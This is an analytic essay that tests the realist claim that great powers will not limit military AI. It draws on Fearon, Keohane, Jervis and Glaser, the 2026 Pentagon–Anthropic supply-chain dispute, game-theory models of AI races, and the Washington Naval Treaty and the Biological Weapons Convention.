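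In this model, B fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger, not a later attack by A. A state that expected its rival to pull far ahead in AI could reason the same way. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to artificial superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building it.

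A related problem arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few small islands from Finland, seemingly to defend Leningrad. The Finnish government refused to cede them, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more. A government that gave up advanced chips or models might likewise find the next demand harder to refuse. Robert Powell (2006), an American game theorist, argues that bargains break down in all these cases for the same reason, a large and rapid shift in power.

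Fearon's model also contains an argument against the realist conclusion. He points out that a rising state whose growing strength might provoke an attack can have a reason to give away or limit the sources of that strength. He interprets an old European practice this way, in which states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. In the example above, B cannot rely on A's promise to behave well, but if A could visibly give up its coming advantage, B would have no reason to attack.

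Capability limits may therefore be more useful than use limits in the situation realists fear. But the state must be able to give up its advantage in a way that its rival can see and that the state itself cannot quickly undo. A state could conceivably do this with a large data centre, but it would be much harder with a trained model, which its owner can copy.

### Rules without a world police force

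When realists say that rules without force do not bind, they mean that such rules will not stop a state from doing what it would otherwise do. A ratified treaty is still legally binding, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Mearsheimer defends a version of the realist view, arguing that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". He defines institutions as sets of rules about how states should cooperate and compete. In his view, states choose whether to obey these rules, and the most powerful states design them to keep or increase their own power. He argues that NATO was basically an American tool for managing power against the Soviet threat, and that the balance of power kept the peace in Europe.

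John Ruggie replied that American leaders after 1945 had institutional aims of their own, which showed in their policy on the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists consistently opposed them. This is good evidence that a great power may value institutions, but weaker evidence that institutions can restrain a great power that wants to ignore them, since the United States had shaped these institutions to suit itself.

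Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) is a more direct challenge, because Keohane accepts the realist picture of states as rational and self-interested. He argued that international cooperation could outlast American dominance, although many scholars had thought it needed a hegemon, a state dominant enough to enforce the rules. Institutions make it easier to negotiate and to learn what others are doing, and they give states a reputation to protect. A state may keep a rule it would like to break, because it expects that others will keep the rule too but will stop if it cheats.

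Keohane's account shows that "force" is ambiguous in the realist premise. If it means a superior authority, the premise is false, because states keep many trade and technical rules that nobody could compel them to keep. If it includes anything the parties can do to one another, the premise is much more plausible. But it then no longer rules out a treaty between great powers, because the United States and China can each punish a violation by resuming whatever they had agreed to stop.

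Mearsheimer answers that Keohane's theory deals with cheating but is of little use where interests fundamentally conflict, and that it was developed for economics. He quotes Charles Lipson, a proponent of the theory, who considered the prospects for cooperation "more impoverished" in security affairs. Fearon's gunslinger example illustrates the reason. A country that breaks a tariff agreement will face higher tariffs next year, but if one secret violation of an arms treaty could decide a war, the threat of later retaliation would not deter it. How well Keohane's account applies to AI therefore depends on how quickly an advantage in AI could become decisive, since an advantage that builds up over years gives the other side time to respond.

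### Realists who favour arms control

Robert Jervis also starts from anarchy in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), but he uses it to explain why states may need arms control. In a security dilemma, a state's efforts to make itself safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain saw the growing German fleet as a mortal threat, because a German victory at sea would open the way for an invasion. British leaders thought their own navy posed no such threat to others, but the Germans knew it could seize their colonies and cut off their trade. AI that finds flaws in software creates a similar problem, because a state can use it to repair its own networks or to break into a rival's.

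Jervis thinks cooperation is most likely when a state could survive being cheated but would suffer badly if cooperation collapsed. Inspections help by giving early warning. So does dividing one large bargain into many small steps, because neither side then loses much from a single betrayal. But he warns against assuming that every rival is merely frightened. British leaders in the 1930s, wanting to avoid the mistakes of 1914, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

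Charles Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, turns this into a general claim about self-help. A rational state should consider every means of becoming safer, including arms build-ups, restraint and international institutions. Glaser agrees with Mearsheimer that institutions only reflect states' interests and constraints, but he still thinks institutions matter, because a state that fails to create a useful one is less secure.

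Glaser is a defensive realist, one of those who think states often benefit from caution under anarchy, while Mearsheimer is an offensive realist. In the early 2000s, offensive realists advised Washington to slow China's economic growth and keep its military inferior, whereas defensive realists advised restraint, for example over missile defence. American chip controls today look more like what the offensive realists recommended.

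Much depends on what each side believes about the other. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard prescription is to deter greedy states, but the same military pressure may make insecure states more dangerous. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the Soviet Union and the United States, which sought restraint for decades, with Britain and France, which did not attempt it in a nineteenth-century naval race. It attributes the difference to conditions linked to self-help.

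These realists agree that states put survival first, but they think rivals can sometimes share an interest in limits. The conclusion that no great power will accept limits therefore depends on offensive realism, a claim specific to AI, or both.

The realist argument could also fail if states accept limits to gain an advantage over their rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that states often use negotiations to compete. A government might accept a cap on AI because it expected the cap to hurt its rival more. If both governments believed this about the same treaty, they could both sign it and be bound by it without sharing any wish for restraint.

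### From no limits to no settlement

Great powers might still write common rules even if they refuse every limit on what they may build. In *All Politics Is Global*, Daniel Drezner argues that governments with large home markets dominate international regulation, and that effective rules follow when those governments agree. In a summary of the book for Cato Unbound (2007), he calls a concert of great powers both necessary and sufficient for such rules. Activists and small states can affect how governments negotiate, but they rarely affect the outcome.

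Drezner argues that whether great powers agree depends on how difficult it would be at home to change their existing rules. The United States and the European Union cooperated on technical internet standards because they gained a lot and had little to change, and they let private bodies run much of the system. Changing their rules on privacy and online speech would have been hard, so each kept its own. They also failed to agree on genetically modified crops, where farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups had a lot at stake. Other countries split between the American and European systems.

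By this reasoning, common AI rules are most likely on technical matters and before national industries have adapted to different laws. China would now have to be part of the concert, and its rules on speech would be very hard to change. Drezner's theory is about markets, so it gives no reason to expect limits on weapons, but it shows why a realist could predict shared rules. Cremona herself writes that rules come from those with the material force to compel others. If so, the United States and China are best placed to write them.

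So the last step of the argument fails for every sense of Digital Westphalia except mutual restraint. Even for mutual restraint it is doubtful, because the reasoning about survival applies mainly to capability limits. A great power could sign a treaty requiring a human decision before any nuclear launch and still keep every model it had. The conclusion that there will be no Digital Westphalia follows only if a settlement must include capability limits. Somebody may reasonably define a settlement that way, but the conclusion then depends largely on that definition.

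### What would refute the argument

Realism as a whole is hard to refute. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), holds that only a change of the international system would make it obsolete, so a single treaty would not disprove it. The claim about AI is much more specific. It would be false if the United States or China ratified a treaty that forbade it to build or do something its armed forces wanted, and then kept the treaty when breaking it would have been to its advantage. A limit on capabilities would be the clearest counterexample. A binding limit on use would also refute the claim as stated, though a realist could still hold the narrower view that great powers refuse limits on capabilities.

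Individual premises are testable too. If both governments privately preferred a mutual limit to an unrestrained race, they would share an interest even if they never signed an agreement. If a state obeyed a burdensome rule that nobody could punish it for breaking, that would count against the claim about force. Political declarations and export controls are weak evidence either way.

The lack of a treaty so far only modestly supports the realists. They predict this outcome, but governments might also have failed to agree because the technology is new or because companies lobbied against limits. The evidence would be stronger if governments refused a limit that was balanced and easy to check.

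Defenders of the argument can protect it from any evidence by changing which limits count as important or which states count as great powers. If Washington and Beijing banned autonomous weapons, defenders could say that such weapons had never mattered. If a great power accepted a serious limit, they could say that the state was no longer one of what Cremona calls the "real powers". Mearsheimer's concession about arms control carries the same risk, because almost any treaty "roughly" reflects the distribution of power if nobody measures that distribution beforehand.

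Legro and Moravcsik (1999) made a similar complaint about realism in general. They argued that many recent realists, particularly defensive realists, had kept only the assumptions of anarchy and rationality and borrowed the rest from the theories they claimed to oppose. Those two assumptions fit nearly anything a sensible state might do. This criticism may mean that Glaser's view should not be called realism, but it does not support Cremona's argument, because states that put survival first could still have good reasons to accept limits.

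Some limits are unimportant. Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), a response to Drezner, repeats his term "sham standards" for rules so loose that they change nothing. An analyst can tell these from real limits by judging a capability's importance before anyone signs, based on what a government spends on it, how its military plans to use it and how hard its negotiators fight to keep it. If a state has paid for a weapon, trained with it and resisted giving it up, nobody can fairly call the weapon unimportant after the state agrees to do without it.

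## Whether AI is a matter of survival for states

Cremona calls the predictive and military performance of AI existential for the major powers. She could mean that a state that fell behind would be conquered or destroyed, or that it would survive but lose its rank, as Britain did after 1945. She could also be describing what leaders believe, since they may talk and spend as if AI decided their country's fate, whether or not it does.

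The realist argument that great powers will not limit their own AI capabilities depends on the claim that AI is a matter of survival for states. Evidence that AI affects a state's rank is weaker support, since states have lost rank without doing everything they could to keep it. A government that wrongly believes it needs AI to survive may refuse limits as firmly as one that is right, but it could also change its mind.

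### What could end a great power

The United States, China and Russia can each answer a nuclear attack with one of their own, using submarines and mobile launchers that are hard to find. A rival with better AI might win a battle over Taiwan, but it could not conquer Washington or Beijing without risking its own cities. AI would threaten such a state's survival mainly if it helped an enemy destroy those weapons first or prevent their launch.

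Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and data processing were already making hidden missiles easier to find. AI could speed this up by searching radar and satellite images for launchers. But the attacker would need almost perfect results. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying them all is about 0.6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent per launcher, the chance of destroying them all is only 37 per cent.

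Real failures would not be independent, because one good decoy could save many launchers and one broken code could expose them all. An attacker could therefore hardly be confident of success, but the defender could not be sure of its safety either.

Cyberattacks on military command are the other route. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave selected organisations its new model, Mythos, so that they could secure their software before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. The jump in exploitation is large, but it doesn't show that AI can disable a nuclear arsenal. Even Stuxnet, whose makers had time to prepare, attacked only one type of equipment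 in one country.

AI could become decisive much faster if it automated AI research and each generation quickly built a better one. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that many heads of AI companies expect AI to compress a century of progress into a few years, a view it rejects. If the executives are right, a state with a lead of a few months might be able to overpower a rival, and the claim that AI is a matter of survival would be much stronger.

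The danger is more immediate for a country without nuclear weapons. Ukraine could lose its independence in a conventional war, so anything that makes its drones more accurate matters to its survival. But the dispute is about whether great powers, which have nuclear weapons, will accept limits.

### What "prediction" covers

In intelligence and war, prediction means using available information to estimate unknown facts, about the present as often as the future. It covers at least four tasks.

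**Intelligence analysis.** Armed forces collect far more satellite images, intercepted messages and drone video than people can examine. AI can translate and sort this material and flag what looks unusual. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, studied an American army corps that used the Maven Smart System, software that combines such data on one screen. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) she reported that about 20 people could match the targeting work of some 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. The corps had practised this only in exercises, without an enemy trying to deceive it.

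**Forecasting.** Governments want to know how likely a coup or an invasion is. AI can produce thousands of such estimates cheaply and update them as news arrives. In contests run by the forecasting site Metaculus in 2026, the best AI systems did about as well as professional human forecasters. But contest questions are mostly about public events, while intelligence services most want to know about hidden plans.

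**Early warning.** AI can combine many weak signs that a rival is preparing an attack, such as fuel deliveries and cancelled leave. But attacks are rare, so even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival prepares an attack on one day in 10,000, and the system detects 99 per cent of real preparations but raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet days. Then only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A government that acted on every alarm would be in more danger than if it had no system.

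**Target selection.** AI matches people or objects to a description of the enemy and recommends what to strike. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *Lavender* (2024) that an Israeli system of that name had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If Abraham's figures are right, the system mainly made target selection faster, and it may have marked thousands of people by mistake.

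### Use in war and military budgets

The clearest measured gain comes from Ukraine. Jammers often cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot shortly before impact, so Ukrainian firms fitted drones with software that keeps them on course without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. This is a large improvement for soldiers at the front, but part of it only restored what Russian jamming had taken away, and Russia can copy the idea.

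The US military confirmed that it used AI in the 2026 Iran conflict and said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The confirmation does not show how much AI affected the fighting.

Spending is better evidence than speeches of whether a state believes AI is a matter of survival. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request, the first to list autonomy and autonomous systems separately, included $13.4 billion for them, about 1.4 per cent of a total of roughly $960 billion. This figure understates the American effort because it leaves out classified work and AI within other programmes, and because most of the money for AI comes from private companies. Even so, the Pentagon requested most of its budget for other things.

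### What governments write

The current American strategy is a memorandum that the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued on 9 January over the signature of Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wants the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. He orders seven projects, including:

- **Swarm Forge**, in which combat units and technology companies look for new ways to fight with AI and against it.
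- **Agent Network**, which develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.
- **Open Arsenal**, which aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years".
- **GenAI.mil**, which gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff.

The memorandum requires suppliers to deliver new models within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a board that can waive any internal rule that slows AI down, except those Congress wrote into law. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment means making AI do what people intend). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy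 Document*.

Hegseth wants officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, but he does not argue that the United States would cease to exist if it lost the AI race. His stated goal is "dominance", which means ranking above other countries.

Chinese military writers describe a progression from mechanised to "informationized" and then "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used in command and decision-making as well as in weapons. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some Chinese strategists expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. Officers use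 military journals to try out ideas, so journal articles are weaker evidence of policy than the white paper or Xi's speech.

Vladimir Putin made the boldest statement in September 2017, when he told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He added, in a less often quoted part of his remarks, that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. In November 2025 he called dependence on foreign AI models a question of sovereignty. Russia was well behind the United States and China in AI both times, so he had an obvious reason to dislike monopolies.

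Countries other than the three military powers also worry about rank and dependence. A French government commission, quoted by Srivastava and Bullock, wrote in 2024 that "our lag in the field of artificial intelligence undermines our sovereignty". Marina Yue Zhang, who studies Chinese technology policy at the University of Technology Sydney, argues in The Diplomat (2025) that breakthroughs such as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 set off "Sputnik moments", in which governments anxious about status spend in reaction to one another.

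Together, these statements are good evidence that leaders think AI will affect their countries' rank, but weaker evidence about survival, because officials also use such language to win budgets and deter rivals.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the American government punished one of its AI suppliers for insisting on two limits on military use. The best account is in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which relies mostly on undisputed facts.

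American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

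In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human involvement, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Hegseth's January memorandum then made "any lawful use" the standard term for AI contracts.

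Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence, on the grounds that Claude was essential.

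Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even on unrelated work. He formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next morning, Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

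Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and he accused the company of demanding a role in operational decisions. He later said Anthropic had stated that the Pentagon would have to call it for permission before making an exception to either prohibition. He also complained that the company had been hostile in the press.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Lawfare knew of only one earlier public use of either law. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic, concluding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and could not see what soldiers asked it. The prohibitions were contract terms that Anthropic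 had no technical means to enforce. The court also noted that officials had continued to discuss using Mythos with Anthropic despite portraying the company as a saboteur. But it accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during what it called an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a department that disliked the model could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a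 national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The two courts applied different laws, but they also weighed the risk differently. Both assessments could be right, because Anthropic cannot alter the Claude that the Pentagon already has, but it trains the next one, and Hegseth wants new models within a month. The Pentagon can test each new model before using it, though no test of a large AI model is complete. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

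The dispute partly supports Cremona, because a great power refused two narrow use limits from a supplier whose product it admired and was willing to do that supplier severe harm over them. But the Pentagon objected to a private company setting the limits. Its own clause allows only lawful uses, so a treaty would still restrict the Pentagon once American law gave effect to it. Anthropic's terms also bound only the United States, and a government might sensibly reject such a limit but accept a treaty that bound China as well.

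The Pentagon's conduct also suggests that no particular model is vital. By September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Claude to competitors, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said that soldiers preferred the newer ChatGPT and that relying on one supplier had been a mistake. He had an interest in saying so, but the Pentagon was able to replace one leading model within months, during a war. AI in general might still be vital even if no single supplier is.

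### Whether a lead is worth so much

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that inventing a technology first decides which country rises. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful in nearly every industry. He argues that countries gain most by spreading these technologies through their whole economies, which depends more on training many ordinary engineers than on training a few brilliant scientists. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States used machine tools more widely, had more people trained to work with them, and became the leading industrial power.

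Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). Using electricity as their main example, they argue that general-purpose technologies affect military strength broadly but after long delays, and mostly through the wider economy. If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in building the best model matters little, and a rival has years to respond. That would also ease the commitment problem Fearon describes, which is worst when power shifts quickly.

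Governments can compete to spread a technology as well as to invent it, so Ding's theory does not remove the rivalry. Zhang thinks China's scale may give it an advantage in diffusion even if its models lag behind the best American ones. Ding's cases also took decades, and AI could spread faster than electricity because a new model needs no new wiring. His argument is strongest against the claim that falling behind at the frontier would soon be fatal. It does not refute the claim about rank, but it makes rank depend on schools and industry as much as on laboratories.

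Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine how soon AI transforms society. The United States, for example, had access to some of the best AI in the world, but its defence officials could not make full use of it. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The government systems did not allow staff to build AI agents or connect the models to their email.

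In his memorandum, Hegseth tries to remove such obstacles by order, and armies at war often change faster than hospitals or law firms. Kapoor and colleagues also distinguish tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, from open-ended ones, where they see it falling further behind. Breaking into a network is mostly easy to check, because the attacker soon knows whether it worked, while judging whether a rival would back down in a crisis is more open-ended. Their argument is therefore less reassuring about cyberattacks than about AI that could plan and win a whole war.

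A model can also perform well in tests and badly in use. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate to its developer but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One reason was that it treated antibiotic prescriptions as a sign of sepsis, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected.

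An enemy, unlike sepsis, tries to avoid detection. If software learns to recognise tanks, the enemy can hide them, build decoys or feed the software false data. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI works best with good data and clear goals, and that both are often missing in war. They expected that commanders who relied on AI would need more human judgement, and that adversaries would attack both the data and the judgement.

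Good information can also fail to change minds. Israeli intelligence obtained Hamas's plan for the 7 October 2023 attack more than a year before it happened, according to *The New York Times*, but officials thought Hamas could not carry it out. A better forecasting system might have produced a different assessment, but officials would still have had to believe it.

Adaptation makes a lasting lead in prediction less likely, but a short lead can still be dangerous, because a state that expected to lose its advantage within a year might be tempted to use it.

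### If AI does threaten survival

If the American government became convinced that Chinese AI could find its submarines or disable its nuclear command, it would want to build the same capability, as realists expect. But it would also have a strong reason to want China to give that capability up, and might give up its own in exchange if it could check that China had complied. The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons partly because both feared destruction. A state may also fear its own systems, for example if an early warning program could start a war by mistake.

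Rank is harder to share than survival because only one country can be first. A limit that preserved the current ranking would please the leader and frustrate the challenger, so Cremona's claim that rivals have no shared interest is more convincing if AI decides rank than if it decides survival. But if AI decides rank, she can no longer argue that states must refuse limits to survive, and a government might accept a lower rank in return for greater safety.

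## Whether rivals can share an interest in limits

Cremona says that rivals have no shared interest in limiting their AI. She could mean that a mutual limit would leave at least one of them worse off. She could also mean that both would gain from a limit but each would gain more by cheating, in which case they do share an interest but have difficulty acting on it. A simple game-theory model separates these two problems.

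### A game of restraint and racing

In a simple example with invented payoffs, two states each choose whether to race for more powerful military AI or restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because both have spent heavily and neither is ahead.

Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing brings a payoff of 5 instead of 3 against a restrained rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a racing rival. Both states therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. The rivals in this prisoner's dilemma still share an interest in a mutual limit, but neither has a reason to keep to it.

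Now suppose that racing is also dangerous. If either state races, or both do, each loses d, the expected cost of a disaster that would hit them both. One state's payoffs are then:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −d |
| Race | 5 − d | 1 − d |

If d is more than 2, racing alone brings a state less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so a state that expects its rival to show restraint does best to restrain itself too. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. But mutual racing is also stable. If its rival is going to race, a state faces the danger whatever it does, and racing gives it 1 − d rather than −d.

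The choice now depends on trust. Compared with racing, a state that restrains itself gains d − 2 if its rival does the same and loses 1 if its rival races. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing if the state thinks the chance that its rival will restrain itself is at least 1/(d − 1). This threshold is one in two when d = 3 and one in four when d = 5.

If d is less than 2, a single round ends in racing, but states usually meet again. Suppose each threatens to race for ever once it catches the other cheating. A cheater gains 2 − d in the round when it cheats, but in every later round it gets 1 − d instead of 3, a loss of 2 + d. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round relative to the current one. The later losses are together worth (2 + d) × w/(1 − w) today. The threat deters cheating if this loss is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies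 to w ≥ (2 − d)/4. The minimum w is 0.5 when there is no danger (d = 0) and 0.25 when d = 1.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If cheating goes unseen for k rounds, the cheater collects 5 − d in each of them and is punished only afterwards. A payoff k rounds away has a weight of wᵏ, so the condition becomes wᵏ ≥ (2 − d)/4. With no danger and four unseen rounds, w must be at least 0.84 instead of 0.5. Much therefore depends on how quickly satellites, inspectors or spies would notice a violation.

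The game assumes that the two states are equally strong and agree on the size of d, and it leaves out companies and generals who profit from a race. Racing for ever also hurts the state that carries out the threat, so a state that has been cheated might prefer to forgive. More seriously, the calculation assumes that there will be later rounds that matter. If one state gained a decisive lead in AI, later rounds would not matter, as in Fearon's gunfight, and w would be close to zero.

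Restraint is also harder to sustain when governments care about relative gains. If each government subtracted half its rival's payoff from its own, d would have to exceed 7 instead of 2 for restraint to be stable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that states value relative capability in this way and treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma.

### Models of AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. Its score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If a rival wins safely, a team is worse off by e, its "enmity", than if it had won safely itself. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's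 success is as bad as a disaster. Another number, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with giving up safety.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose 0.5 and run a 50 per cent risk of disaster, while five teams run an 80 per cent risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk.

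With μ = 2 and full enmity, the risk surprisingly rises as the teams learn more. The formulas give no risk if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. That would be a problem for arms control, which depends on openness.

It depends, however, on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, let luck affect the result. In their model, a state with a half-point lead might win 73 per cent of the time when the outcome is fairly uncertain, and 99 per cent in a very decisive race, where the higher score nearly always wins. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when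 the race is highly decisive. Otherwise public knowledge reduces the risk, because states compete less when they discover a wide gap in capabilities.

A state that is behind in a technology race can be as dangerous as the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe find that the laggard holds back from a risky technology if it is far behind or only moderately hostile to the leader, but may take the risk if it is close behind and very hostile. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, suggests a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can hold without outside enforcement, but when the benefits of leading are large, it works only if the gap between the two states is within a certain range.

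None of these models is about a treaty to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race for artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful thinking. It assumes that racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they fear each other's lead more. Between these cases, they face a trust problem like the one in the game above. In a further case, which is possible only when one state is ahead, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

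Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are narrow today but widening, as more people fear losing control of AI. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, though the group devotes much of its model to cases in which a moratorium fails.

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh think their results on rival firms may extend to the United States and China. In their paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, while at intermediate risk either outcome is stable. In the simple game, firms race however great the danger. They hold back in this model because the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, so the leader can reduce it by pausing alone.

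Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows that slow detection can keep both firms racing until disaster, because each would learn too late that its rival had stopped. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

In the bleakest model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. The right-hand column of the table shows how this can happen. Once a state is certain that its rival will race, it suffers d whether or not it races too, so the size of d does not affect its choice.

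*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion by giving mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2 and mutual racing 1. With those payoffs, and nothing for restraint alone, a state should restrain itself if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This conclusion depends mostly on the payoffs chosen. All these models are more useful for identifying what matters, such as the speed of detection and the size of the shared danger, than for predicting what Washington and Beijing will do.

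### What great powers have given up

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that their taxpayers could hardly afford. In February 1922 they joined France and Italy in signing the Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the total weight of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the parties stopped building such ships for ten years, and they scrapped dozens that were in service or half finished.

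The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies then competed in cruisers until a further treaty capped the three largest cruiser fleets in 1930. Japan's naval officers resented their lower ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, five years before Pearl Harbor.

The limit on battleships is a better counterexample to Cremona than any nuclear treaty. Admirals regarded battleships as the measure of naval power, yet their governments accepted a binding capability limit on them that lasted more than a decade. The governments agreed mainly to save money rather than because of a shared danger. It also helped that battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch.

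The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought these weapons were unreliable on the battlefield and worried that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help weaker countries.

The convention did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding part of it behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and a Russian president acknowledged the military's role only in 1992.

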